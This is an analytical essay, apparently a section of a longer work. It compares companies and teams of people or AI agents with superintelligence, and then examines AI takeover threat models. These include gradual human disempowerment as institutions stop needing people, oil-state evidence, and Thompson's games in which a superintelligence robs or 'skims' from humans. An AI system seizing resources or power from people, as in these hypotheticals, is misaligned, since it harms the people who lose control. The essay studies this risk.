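Yudkowsky accepted that companies far outperform individuals at work that people can divide among themselves, but he thought a company would play Go little better than its strongest player. Psychologists have compared groups with individuals for about a century, and their results mostly fit this picture, with some exceptions. Computer scientists have recently run similar experiments on teams of AI agents, which help show whether machines face the same limits.

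### How groups get ahead

A group's simplest advantage is that it has more workers. AI Impacts gives the example of ten therapists, who can see ten times as many patients as one, though none of them does anything a single therapist couldn't. Division of labour also widens the range of things a group can do, because people who specialise learn different things. A hospital can treat many more kinds of illness than any of its doctors. It is usually easier to teach someone a known procedure than to let them work it out alone.

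Groups can also average their opinions. In a 1924 experiment that AI Impacts summarises, Gordon asked people to estimate an object's weight. The group averages were more accurate than the individual estimates, and larger groups did better than smaller ones. Averaging works because high and low guesses partly cancel. If the errors are independent, the typical error of an average of *n* guesses is the individual error divided by √*n*, so averaging a hundred guesses cuts the error to a tenth.

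People's errors are rarely independent, though, since they read the same newspapers and attend the same schools. If the correlation between any two people's errors is *r*, a crowd of *n* people is worth only this many independent ones:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

If the errors in people's estimates have a correlation of 0.1 with each other, averaging ten people's estimates is about as accurate as averaging five independent ones. Averaging a thousand is equivalent to averaging 9.9 independent estimates, and adding more people never raises that number above ten.

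People in groups also catch each other's mistakes. In an experiment by Shaw, most of the suggestions that groups rejected were wrong, and someone other than the person who made the suggestion usually spotted the problem.

Markets gather knowledge without discussion. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that much useful knowledge is scattered among people who could never report it all to a central planner, and that prices let them act on it anyway. If a copper mine floods, the price of copper rises, and a builder a thousand miles away switches to plastic pipes without hearing about the flood. But a price only shows how scarce something is relative to demand, so the builder can't learn from it how to design a better pipe.

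A company can use the same mechanism internally through a prediction market. If a ticket that pays $1 when a project finishes on time trades at 70 cents, the price implies a roughly 70 per cent chance that it will. Arbital allows that a company whose market had enough traders and money might, in a limited area, make forecasts that no individual could reliably improve on. But this works only for questions that will soon be settled, and it doesn't give the company a way to think of a better strategy.

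### Puzzles in the laboratory

Social scientists often cited Shaw's 1932 experiment as proof that groups solve problems better than individuals. Lorge and Solomon (1955) re-examined the first half of it in *Two Models of Group Behavior in the Solution of Eureka-Type Problems*. Shaw had divided a social psychology class into five groups of four and 21 people who worked alone, and given them the same three puzzles. Two were about crossing a river in a small boat, one of them with the rule that cannibals must never outnumber missionaries. The third was about moving a stack of three discs without putting a larger disc on a smaller one.

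| Puzzle | Individuals who solved it | Groups that solved it | Expected share of groups if one able member is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husbands and wives crossing a river | 3 of 21 (14%) | 3 of 5 (60%) | 46% |
| Missionaries and cannibals | 0 of 21 (0%) | 3 of 5 (60%) | 0% |
| Moving the discs | 2 of 21 (10%) | 2 of 5 (40%) | 33% |

Overall, the groups succeeded in 8 of 15 attempts and the individuals in 5 of 63. Groups would have an advantage even if their members didn't help each other, because a group of four has four chances of including someone who could solve the puzzle alone. If a share *p* of individuals can solve it, the chance that a random group contains at least one of them is 1 − (1 − *p*)⁴, which gives the last column of the table. For two of the puzzles, the groups did only slightly better than this, and chance could easily explain the difference. The exception is the missionaries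 puzzle, which three groups and no individuals solved.

Lorge and Solomon thought that group members might also pool partial abilities. Suppose a puzzle has two stages, and 15 per cent of people can manage both, 15 per cent only the first, 15 per cent only the second and 55 per cent neither. About 61 per cent of random groups of four would then succeed, including some in which no member could have solved the whole puzzle alone. Lorge and Solomon chose these percentages to fit Shaw's results, so the calculation shows only that pooling could explain those results. The mistakes people made on the husbands puzzle give pooling some support, since 13 of the 21 individuals got the first move wrong but none of the groups did.

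The table shows why it matters what we compare a group with. *When None of Us Perform Better than All of Us Together* distinguishes weak synergy, in which a group does better than its average member, from strong synergy, in which it does better than its best member. Groups often fail to achieve even weak synergy. Strong synergy is more relevant to whether organisations are superhuman, because a company that only matches its best employee can do nothing that one human couldn't.

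Strong synergy does happen. In *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems* (2006), people had to work out which of ten numbers each of ten letters stood for. On each turn they proposed a sum written in letters, saw the answer in letters, and tested a guess about the code. Groups of three, four or five needed fewer turns than the best of the same number of people working alone, but groups of five did no better than groups of three. Scientific American reports that the study involved 760 students and that pairs performed only as well as two people working separately.

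An older experiment also raises doubts about whether larger groups do better. In 1952 Taylor and Faust had individuals, pairs and groups of four play a version of twenty questions. According to AI Impacts, groups outperformed individuals, but groups of four did no better than pairs. *Fluency Flexibility and Originality as a Function of Group Size*, a study of creativity in groups, reports that the groups of four solved more of the problems. The two summaries may describe different measures, such as the number of questions asked and the number of problems solved. The creativity study also cites Gibb's 1951 finding that people in larger groups felt more inhibited about contributing, which could explain why extra members add so little.

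The kind of task seems to matter more than the size of the group. In *Task complexity moderates group synergy*, Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues (2021) varied a task's complexity, meaning how many components it had and how much they depended on one another. Teams were more efficient than even the most efficient individual on the complex versions, but not on the simple ones. Thorndike (1938) found that groups were better than individuals at solving crosswords but not at making them. A likely reason is that everyone can see whether a suggested answer fits the grid, whereas making a good crossword requires many choices that have to suit each other and have no single right answer.

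### Are some groups more intelligent in general?

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this tendency as general intelligence. In *Evidence for a collective intelligence factor in the performance of human groups* (2010), Woolley and colleagues looked for an equivalent in groups. They gave 699 people, in 192 groups of two to five, a range of tasks such as visual puzzles, brainstorming and negotiation.

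Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the rest. A single factor, which Woolley and colleagues called *c*, accounted for about 43 per cent of the variation in groups' scores. It correlated only weakly (0.15) with the average intelligence of the members. In the first study, it correlated more strongly (0.52) with how well groups later played draughts against a computer. Groups scored higher on *c* when their members shared speaking turns more equally and were better at reading emotions from photographs of people's eyes.

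The original researchers and their collaborators have repeated the result several times. In *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines*, for example, the main factor accounted for 49 per cent of the variation among groups that met face to face and 41 per cent among groups that could only exchange text. A later analysis by Riedl and colleagues combined 22 of the team's own studies, covering 1,356 groups, and found a figure of 44 per cent.

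Other researchers have had less success reproducing the factor. *g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) reviewed 19 samples and found that every attempt involving Woolley or her collaborators succeeded, while every independent attempt failed at least partly. About 80 per cent of the studies were too small to detect the relevant correlations reliably. *High-performing teams* (Rowe, Hattie and Munro, 2024) reports a study of 85 students in 29 groups, which is also a small sample. Two factors fitted the results better than one, and there was no significant link with turn-taking, reading emotions or the share of women. Bates and Gupta had earlier found that the members' own intelligence accounted for around 80 per cent of the differences between groups.

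Whoever is right, *c* is weaker evidence about superhuman organisations than its name suggests. It ranks groups against other groups, so even a group with a very high score might do worse than its cleverest member. The groups also had at most six people and worked together for a few hours, so they were very different from a ministry with a hundred thousand employees.

### Chess, aircraft and the limits of size

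In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, played a game over the internet against "the World", a team that anyone could join and that chose its moves by vote. Kasparov won despite the World's enormous advantage in numbers. Arbital treats the game as evidence that even a huge group may be unable to beat one exceptional person at a task like chess. A single game against the best player alive isn't much evidence, and the World may well have played better than nearly all of its members would have played alone.

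Arbital contrasts chess with aircraft design. Boeing can probably design a far better passenger aircraft than any of its engineers could alone. Once its teams have agreed on sizes, weights and connections, one can work on the wing while another works on the landing gear. A team of chess players can divide up the lines of play they examine, but someone still has to compare the resulting positions and choose one move. Arbital thinks corporate strategy is more like Go than like aircraft design, and that companies are usually worse strategists than their smartest employee.

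Even when people can divide the work, they have to communicate. A group of *n* people contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs who might need to talk to each other. Ten people form 45 pairs and a thousand form 499,500, so a group a hundred times as large has about eleven thousand times as many pairs.

Organisations avoid most of this with a hierarchy. If everyone except the head reports to exactly one person, a thousand people need only 999 channels, but messages have to travel further. In a company with three layers of staff below its head and ten people under each manager, a message between two junior employees in different divisions may pass through five other people. If a tenth of what matters gets lost at each of the six handovers, only about half of it arrives.

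Some steps also have to wait for others. Suppose a tenth of a project must happen in sequence and the rest divides perfectly. Ten workers finish it about 5.3 times as fast as one, a hundred workers 9.2 times as fast and a thousand 9.9 times as fast. No number of workers can make it more than ten times as fast, because the sequential tenth takes as long as it would with one worker. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. The formula is the same as for a crowd with correlated errors, with the sequential share in place of the correlation.

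The scientific community is probably the largest group that works on hard intellectual problems, and adding people to it seems to have produced much less than a proportional increase in major discoveries. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* estimated, from four lists of major advances, that the number of advances per scientist fell by a factor of between 1,000 and 10,000 from 1800 to 2000. The commenter blamed poor organisation, since researchers can read only a tiny fraction of what their colleagues publish. Other commenters thought that earlier scientists had made the easier discoveries. One, who had worked on graphene, a form of carbon one atom thick, said that an early experiment took a sheet of it and a few wires, whereas publishable work a few years later required stacking flawless layers and then destroying the surface underneath. The graphene researcher added that if organisation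 were the whole problem, science could shrink to its size in the 1700s without slowing down, which seems very unlikely. The estimate is unpublished, and it can't separate the two explanations.

### Teams of AI agents

AI agents exchange messages quickly and their owner can copy them, which might let them escape these limits. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough test so far. It compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 combinations of model, team structure and task. Teams and single agents had the same tools and roughly the same total computing. The strongest of the nine models were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer systems have since overtaken.

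The best result for teams came from financial analysis. Single agents scored 0.349 on average, and teams in which one agent coordinated the others scored 0.631, which is 81 per cent higher. One agent could study a company's official filings while another read the news and a third assessed its operations, and the coordinator then combined their findings.

The worst result came from a planning task in the game Minecraft, where every kind of team did worse than a single agent. Agents that worked separately and merged their results at the end scored 0.170, compared with 0.568 for one agent alone. Records of individual attempts show that teams did worse because they divided the work needlessly. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall, while a team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the stock. Across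 all the tasks and types of team, the average effect of using a team was almost exactly zero.

Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent when the single agent already succeeded more than about 45 per cent of the time. Kim and colleagues consider this their best-supported pattern, but the statistical term that measures it most directly became uncertain once they allowed for having only six sets of tasks. If the pattern is real, teams will help less with a given task as models improve, though better models will also make harder tasks worth attempting.

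Communication between agents also added turns of reasoning. A team with a coordinator needed 27.7 turns on average, compared with 7.2 for a single agent. Kim and colleagues' formula predicts about 157 turns for ten agents. In a separate test with up to nine agents, one of the smaller models did best in a team of seven and worse in larger teams.

*Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found similar limits. Performance rose and then fell as the number of agents grew, and the amount of text they had to process grew with the square of that number, roughly as the number of pairs of agents does. On logical reasoning, the accuracy of an older model, Llama 3.1, fell by 27 per cent between one agent and eight, because the agents repeated each other and followed inconsistent lines of argument.

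Another drawback of copying is that identical agents tend to make the same mistakes, like a crowd with correlated errors. In *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026), two agents that differed from each other matched or beat 16 identical ones across seven sets of tests. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a way to estimate from a small trial how many of a team's agents contribute independent evidence. In some cases that number has a fixed ceiling, and agents beyond it add nothing. Yudkowsky is probably right that copies would be easier to coordinate than new employees, but a thousand copies would offer far less variety of opinion than a thousand different people.

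Diversity doesn't always help either, because a weak member with a different point of view can still be mostly wrong. When Kim and colleagues mixed models of different ability under a coordinator on a web-research task, the mixed teams scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams made up only of the strong model.

A team of weaker agents can also beat a stronger one working alone. In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026), a coordinator directed a few specialists, all of them small models, on tasks that relied heavily on tools such as search. These teams could outperform much larger single models with the same tools. Most of the benefit came from the coordinator's ability, which fits Miles's point that a company's strategy is limited by the judgement of the people who choose it. However, Kim and colleagues found that strong specialists mattered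 more than a strong coordinator on their web-research task. The results may differ because the tasks were different.

AI developers may still gain a lot from very large numbers of agents. Kim and colleagues held the total amount of computing roughly constant, so each extra agent left less for the others. A developer with enough chips can give every new agent a full share, just as a company pays each new employee a full salary. This is expensive. Kim and colleagues cite Anthropic's own report that its agents used 15 times as many tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes), but that figure doesn't measure how much more the agents achieved. Results from teams of nine or 16 agents are also weak evidence about teams of thousands, and Kim and colleagues leave open whether much larger groups would start to specialise and organise themselves or be slowed down by messages.

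AI systems may also be able to get around the limits in ways that people can't. Agents now communicate mostly in text, which loses much of what the writer had worked out. Kim and colleagues suggest that models could share their internal states instead. This might eventually produce something closer to Yudkowsky's single bigger mind than to a company whose staff communicate very quickly. Developers can also replace every agent with a better one overnight. Kim and colleagues found that more capable models did better under every team structure, with no sign of the benefit levelling off.

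### Which superintelligence an organisation resembles

Organisations are a reasonable stand-in for collective superintelligence, at least when its members are about as capable as people. A thousand such agents would have as many possible communication channels between them as a thousand employees, and would have to wait for the same steps that have to be done in order. Like a company, they would probably be very good at auditing accounts or designing aircraft and much less impressive at choosing a strategy. They would be more alike than employees are, which would make them easier to direct but more likely to share a blind spot.

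Organisations are a poor analogue for a speed superintelligence. As Arbital puts it, "speed does not parallelize", so a company can't think faster than its members, and it often thinks more slowly. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of someone stealing chewing gum from a Target shop. An employee can try to stop the thief at once, but only because the company spent months or years working out its procedures beforehand. If the company had to deliberate as a whole about the theft, the thief would be gone before it decided what to do. A mind that ran a hundred times faster than a person would speed up every part of a project, including the steps that must be done in sequence. It would finish a hundred times sooner on the project that a thousand workers can finish ten times sooner, unless it had to wait for an outside process, such as concrete setting.

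The quality form is harder to judge, because groups sometimes do things that none of their members could do alone. Three of Shaw's groups solved the missionaries puzzle, which none of the 21 people working alone managed. But at least one student could probably find each step of the solution, and the others could see that it worked. However large a group is, it will miss a step that no member can think of, or that no member recognises as right when someone proposes it. A company facing a machine that could reliably find such steps would be in much the same position as the World facing Kasparov, except that the company might not understand how it had lost.

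## Are institutions kept in check because they are made of people?

However capable a company becomes, it can't do anything unless people work for it. Grace listed this among the possible reasons why corporations haven't ruined the world. States and firms depend on people who can refuse to cooperate. Workers can strike or find another employer, soldiers can refuse to fire, taxpayers can hide their income or emigrate, and customers can shop elsewhere. Citizens of a democracy can also vote the government out. An institution that treats people badly enough will therefore find it harder to act. Even the East India Company, which had its own army, needed Indian soldiers and financiers.

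A commenter on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a post about how people might slowly lose control to AI, argues that even terrible governments have mostly not starved or killed a large fraction of their citizens, so "we already survive misaligned superintelligence on a regular basis". But the commenter thinks this holds only while the economy can't run without people.

Being needed hasn't always protected people. The Khmer Rouge killed or starved roughly a fifth of Cambodia's population in under four years, although they relied on those people to grow rice. Slave owners depended completely on their slaves and used violence to stop them from leaving. An institution's need for people restrains it only if they can refuse, and if forcing them would be worse for the institution than treating them better. That need doesn't protect people the institution would rather be rid of.

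### What changes when machines do the work

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that AI could remove this restraint without any system plotting to take over. Kulveit and colleagues think the economy, the state and culture serve people fairly well partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting or boycotting a company. All three also depend on human labour and thought, so they have to keep people alive, educated and reasonably willing to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more than deliberate steering, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

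They begin with the economy. Workers have received about 60 per cent of US national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of it. People earn money by working and spend it on what they want, so firms make what people want. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and left people to do others. AI might take over nearly all mental work, including any new jobs that appear.

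Competition would speed this up. A firm that had a person check every decision would be slower than rivals that let AI choose suppliers and investments. Workers and employers would also stop paying for training in skills they expect machines to have soon. As wages shrank, people would matter less as customers. In the milder outcome, people would grow richer but lose their say over what the economy produces. In the worse one, AI-run businesses would outbid them for land and energy, and some people would be unable to afford necessities even though the economy appeared to be booming.

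The state would need people less in several ways at once. If it taxed the profits of AI instead of wages, it would have less reason to educate its citizens or keep them productive. Today a government can't antagonise its soldiers and police too much, because they might overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Automated forces wouldn't pose that threat, and better surveillance might let a government stop protests before they started. Elections could continue, but politicians might rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass and even to explain existing law to them.

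A general strike shows how much the source of revenue matters. Suppose a state collects 100 units a year and needs at least 50 to pay its soldiers, police and creditors. At first, 80 of the 100 units come from taxes on labour. Later, only 20 do, and the rest comes from businesses run by AI. In both cases, everyone stops work for a year:

| | State that taxes mainly labour | State that taxes mainly AI |
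|---|---|---|
| Normal revenue from labour | 80 | 20 |
| Normal revenue from other sources | 20 | 80 |
| Revenue lost in the strike | 80 | 20 |
| Revenue left | 20 | 80 |
| Compared with the 50 it needs | 30 short | 30 to spare |

If the strikers want a reform that would cost the government 30 units a year, the first state saves money by giving in and the second by refusing. The real difference would probably be larger, because the table holds other revenue constant. A general strike also wipes out most of the profits of companies staffed by people, and the taxes on those profits, while AI-run companies could keep operating.

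The second state may also pay its citizens an income to replace their wages. If so, it can respond to the strike by stopping the payments. The strikers could still vote the government out, but they would have little to threaten it with if it ignored the result.

Culture is the hardest part of the argument to test. Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as ideas and customs, some helpful and some harmful, that spread from person to person. A custom that ruined the people who followed it usually died out with them, which limited how harmful a lasting custom could be. If AI systems can create ideas and pass them on, an ideology could survive without healthy human followers.

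Their early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users shared their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and these texts entered the training data of later models. Other companies' models now adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting. But Sydney spread because people found it fascinating, so it is weak evidence that a culture could do without people.

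Kulveit and colleagues expect that using one of these systems to correct another would move the problem from one to the other. Taxing AI and sharing out the money would protect people's incomes, but would make them dependent on the state just as it came to need them less. Giving voters more power over the state would help, unless AI-made culture had already changed what voters wanted. Companies that profit from AI could also spend some of the money on lobbying and advertising for more use of AI, much as tobacco companies did for cigarettes.

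### Whether owners and rulers would keep control

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that most people could lose influence this way, but doubts that everyone would. People who lose their wages can still own shares, and AI can invest for them. If AI systems don't earn wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If they do earn wages, competition among copies might drive their pay down to the cost of the computers they run on, and governments could tax whatever was left. People with money would also decide which cultural products sold.

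The author finds it especially hard to see how presidents and the heads of AI companies would lose control if their AI really served them. They could ask it what was about to happen, and only a few dozen of them would need to agree on a response. The author guesses that an outcome where developers solve the technical problem of alignment but everyone loses power anyway is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

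In the discussion below the post, several of the paper's authors defended their argument by pointing out that shares have value only while the state enforces property rights. A worker who loses his savings can earn more, but a pensioner who loses his pension may starve, and in a fully automated economy everyone would be in the pensioner's position. Another reply was that many people can't legally invest in the most promising private companies. A commenter answered that these legal limits restrict AI systems at least as much as humans. The post's author added that the limits would concentrate economic power among the humans allowed to invest, at the expense of other humans and of AI.

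The exchange about rulers was about whom the AI would serve. An AI that faithfully serves a government department might not serve the minister in charge, let alone the voters. One author compared future leaders to the British king. Officials once collected customs for a king who could decide how to spend the money. Their successors still work in the king's name, but he now has almost no say in how it is spent. Another commenter objected that English kings didn't lose power so quietly, since Charles I was executed and James II was deposed. On this view, rulers losing control to AI would probably notice and fight, and the result would look more like a sudden takeover than gradual disempowerment.

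A more troubling reply was that rulers might see what was coming and accept it. Someone might agree to be rich and powerful for a century and then let an AI take over. Others would then have to make similar bargains to keep up. This could happen without anyone being deceived, but only if the people with the most to lose cared little about the distant future and failed to agree on a limit that would benefit them all.

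Whether the outcome counts as an AI takeover depends on whether a few people stay in control. This matters less to everyone else, who would lose the protection of being needed either way. In *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches*, Kulveit complains that readers often accept that AI could make workers unnecessary, then focus on details of the economic model instead of considering what this would do to states. That may be true of some readers, but the post that raised the doubt about rulers did discuss states and culture, and its doubt is fair.

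Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises the scenario because all its feedback makes matters worse, whereas real societies also resist. People respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened. For example, customers who fear that a bank will fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Workers who expect to lose their jobs might therefore organise long before AI can replace them. Jedlička thinks the anticipation of advanced AI could by itself cause major conflict.

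He is right that the paper has no detailed account of strikes, parties or protest movements. It does consider whether people would notice and try to stop the process, and predicts that competition would defeat those who resisted. His point about anticipation is more useful, because it concerns timing. A strike has a good chance of success while the state still relies on wages for 80 units of its revenue. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests leaving most of the work on gradual disempowerment until the problem becomes clearer, when AI could help solve it. But people who wait until they are clearly unnecessary will have lost much of their bargaining power.

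Some people doubt that the outcome would be bad. In a comment on Kulveit's *Gradual Disempowerment* post (2025), Matthew Barnett points out that the aristocracy lost influence because of the industrial revolution, and that few people now regret it. The comparison shows that a group can lose power peacefully and without disaster. However, the aristocrats lost power to other people, in societies that still needed human work and could employ the aristocrats' grandchildren. Whether it would be good for AI systems to gain power at everyone's expense depends mostly on what they would do with it.

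*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes using company law to create corporations through which AI agents would act. In response to the objection that these corporations would hasten disempowerment, it argues that the returns from automation have to go somewhere, and that a human owner won't be inclined to let an AI spend the company's assets on its own whims. For other kinds of disempowerment, it recommends political remedies, which would weaken if Kulveit and colleagues are right about the state.

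### Evidence from oil states

Every state so far has needed its people, but some have needed their taxes much less than others. Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government relies largely on income from abroad, such as oil revenue. If governments listen to people because they need their taxes, rentier states should be less democratic than other states.

Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, tested this on 113 states between 1971 and 1997. He measured reliance on oil by the value of fuel exports relative to the size of the economy, and democracy on a scale from 0 to 10. He controlled for income, religion, membership of the OECD group of rich countries and how democratic each state had been five years earlier. A one-standard-deviation increase in reliance on oil was associated with a 0.49-point fall in democracy over five years. For a state as reliant on oil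 as Kuwait or Nigeria, the estimated loss was 1.5 points.

Exports of food and other crops had no such effect. This fits the theory, since farming employs many people and brings the government less money. But taxation seems to explain only part of the pattern. States that raised more of their revenue from taxes were more democratic, but accounting for this reduced the estimated effect of oil by only 17 per cent. Oil money can also pay for patronage and police.

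Comparing countries is a poor way to isolate the effect of oil, because Saudi Arabia differs from Denmark in many other ways. Researchers can avoid much of this problem with a "fixed-effects" model, which compares each country with its own past and so removes the influence of anything about the country that never changes. Ross reported in a footnote that when he used one, the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant.

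Haber and Menaldo made this their main criticism in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They assembled data going back to 1800, followed countries over time and found no tendency for resource wealth to support autocracy. They judged that at most eight of 53 states that relied on natural resources might have suffered politically.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that both sides were partly right. From 1940 to 1980, autocracies with and without significant oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, those without significant oil did so more than twice as often as those with it. The difference remained when they used fixed effects. They also objected that Haber and Menaldo had not compared the 53 states with states that had few resources, which made much more progress towards democracy.

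Their explanation is that a handful of foreign companies kept most of the profits from oil until governments took over the industry in the 1970s, so oil did little for autocrats before then. Ross was defending his own earlier finding, and other things also changed for oil states in those years, but the timing fits the theory. The pattern isn't universal either. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* reports research by Thad Dunning showing that Latin American countries with oil were more democratic on average than their neighbours.

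The evidence from oil states is good enough to justify taking the worry about AI seriously, though the comparison is loose. Ross counted taxes on company profits together with taxes on wages, so a state that taxed AI companies would look like an ordinary tax-funded state in his data. Oil can free a state from relying on its citizens' taxes, but the state still needs people to staff its army, police and ministries, and AI might remove that need too. Oil also doesn't make people worse at competing for other work, whereas AI could enrich the state and make its citizens unemployable at the same time.

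Oil states are also a poor guide to how badly people would live. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is clearly wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Ross cites research suggesting that the Saudi government spent its oil money on programmes that reduced the pressure for democracy. People there lack political power but many live comfortably, which resembles the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe. A rich government may spend generously to keep the peace, as long as its people could still cause trouble.

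### Soldiers and the vote

States' dependence on soldiers may also have helped people gain rights. Kulveit and colleagues cite the historian Charles Tilly for the view that states became more responsive because they relied on their populations. A government that needed a motivated mass army had reason to educate ordinary people and extend their political rights. If so, a state that fought with autonomous weapons would lose one of its reasons for giving people the vote.

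Conscription can't fully explain why states extended the vote. The Soviet Union conscripted millions of men but never gave them a meaningful vote. Women got the vote in most democracies without being conscripted. The need for soldiers probably made it harder for governments to refuse people's demands, but parties and movements still had to make those demands.

Armies also restrain governments more directly. Soldiers, whether conscripts or professionals, may refuse a ruler's order to fire on a crowd. Automation would remove this restraint even in countries that gave up conscription long ago. This might also happen sooner than changes in taxation, because a government can buy machines for its security forces while most of its citizens still have jobs.

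### How much institutions still need people

The labour share of about 60 per cent suggests that firms and governments still depended heavily on people when Kulveit and colleagues wrote in early 2025. But this measure is slow and crude, and it could stay level for years while employees handed more and more of their decisions to AI. Kulveit and colleagues would therefore also track AI's own share of the economy and the proportion of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems.

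*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models, suggests why the number of people an institution employs may be a misleading measure of human control. It predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI working alone. If such teams outperform people without AI but produce work that reflects human values less well, economically and culturally important work could drift away from those values while people still hold the jobs. The Brazilian city that used ChatGPT to draft legislation still had human legislators, and the American judges who draft opinions with AI still sign them. These officials can reject the AI's suggestions, but this is a weaker safeguard if they lose the habit of working without it.

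Institutions' dependence on people is therefore reassuring now, but there will be reason for alarm as AI removes it. It helps explain why humanity has survived powerful states and companies, and a similar dependence restrains AI systems that need people to run power stations and chip factories. But the better AI becomes at replacing people, the less we can infer from this history about what institutions will do. The change would also be uneven, since an army might automate before a hospital does, and a rich state before a poor one.

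How much people can keep may depend on what they have secured beforehand. Ross observed that large oil discoveries had no discernible effect on democracy in Norway, Britain or the United States, which were all rich, and his model predicts much less damage in rich countries than in poor ones. The proposal for token taxes (taxes on the use of AI) is likewise for governments to pass them before they lose their reasons to look after citizens. A later government could repeal such a tax or keep the proceeds, but this would be harder where courts, elections and a human army still worked. Norway's experience suggests that sudden wealth need not destroy these institutions, though its government still needed Norwegians for almost everything except the oil money.

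## Do powerful institutions counterbalance one another?

Even institutions that no longer needed people would have to deal with each other. A company that cheats its customers may lose them to a competitor, and if a state invades its neighbours, they may join forces against it. Parliament eventually brought the East India Company under control. Perhaps powerful AI systems would restrain one another in the same way, so that none could take over even if many wanted to.

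This would stop one AI system from dominating the others, but it might do little to protect people. If AI systems became far more capable than humans, we would no longer be one of the competing powers, and we would need the rivalry among AI systems to protect bystanders too.

### The argument from competition

Optimists about competition point out that most outcomes today, such as market prices, depend on interactions among many people and organisations, not on any single king or tycoon. They expect AI to fit this pattern, with enormous numbers of copies of hundreds of designs working in firms that compete for customers.

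In one version of the argument, an AI-run cat-food company decides to conquer the world so that it can make as much cat food as it likes. While it built an army, its competitors would improve their recipes and win over its customers. It would also face police forces and armies that have their own AI, specialise in stopping coups and start with far more weapons. Every other AI firm would have a reason to help them, because a successful coup would strip those firms of their property too.

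None of these systems would have to care about people. Most bakers work largely for the money, and customers still get their bread. Theft and violence usually destroy more than the thieves gain, so even selfish agents have a reason to support property rights. The optimists think AI firms would keep the existing rules because they would develop within an economy that already used them. People could also hire several AI advisers, much as they hire lawyers, and have them watch each other, rewarding the first to report a plot and penalizing any that knew and kept quiet.

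If this is right, some attempts to make AI safer would backfire. Putting all advanced AI into a single government project, for example, would remove the rivals that were supposed to keep it in check.

James Madison used similar reasoning in *Federalist* No. 51 (1788), an essay defending the proposed American constitution. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he wrote. He wanted officials in each branch of government to have the legal means and a personal motive to resist the others, so that liberty wouldn't depend on officials being good.

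But Madison regarded this rivalry as a backup. He called the government's dependence on the people the "primary control", which AI might remove. He also warned that a majority united by a common interest would make the rights of the minority insecure. His remedy was a large country with so many interests and religious sects that a majority would rarely unite behind an injustice. The same remedy might work for AI systems if their interests were equally varied, but it would fail if they had a strong common interest that people didn't share.

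### Thompson's competing superintelligences

Thompson (2026), an economist, examines the idea with a series of simple games in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*. He grants much of the standard case for AI risk. His artificial superintelligence (ASI) gives no weight to human welfare. Its goal is to make paperclips, which requires zinc that people own. The ASI can buy the zinc or steal it.

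In the first game, people can still punish the ASI, perhaps by limiting its electricity. The ASI would most like to steal zinc without being punished, but it would rather buy zinc than steal it and be punished. It therefore buys zinc if it expects punishment, and it expects punishment only if people would be worse off tolerating the theft than punishing it.

Thompson then makes the ASI too strong to punish and gives it equally strong rivals. Each ASI can rob the people in its own area but can't rob the other ASIs. The game goes on forever, and people can move some of their zinc production to a rival's area, where Thompson assumes they would lose less. If the local ASI ever takes everything, they leave for good. It can instead "skim", taking little enough that they prefer to stay.

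Let *S* be the ASI's gain in a year when it takes everything, *T* its gain in a year when it skims, and *s* its gain in each year after people have left. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the value it puts on a tonne of zinc next year compared with a tonne now. Skimming forever is worth *T*/(1 − δ), and taking everything is worth *S* + δ*s*/(1 − δ). The ASI therefore skims if:

δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*

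Suppose that *S* is 100 tonnes, *T* is 40 and *s* is 10. If the ASI takes everything, it gets 60 more tonnes this year but 30 fewer in every later year. It therefore skims if δ is at least 60/90, or two-thirds. An ASI would skim if it valued next year's zinc at 90 per cent of this year's, but would take everything if it valued it at half.

This is the favorable outcome of the second game, yet people still pay tribute forever. The ASI never buys zinc, because skimming is cheaper.

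People also have to be able to leave and take their output with them. Rulers have often prevented this, as East Germany did in 1961 when it built a wall through Berlin to stop mass emigration. People can't take mines or farmland with them. If the ASI wants a mine and doesn't need the miners, those who flee will leave behind what it wants.

### Why a ruler might leave its subjects something

In Thompson's next game, people cannot leave, either because one ASI is much stronger than the others or because the ASIs have agreed not to compete. Thompson takes his answer for this case from the economist Mancur Olson.

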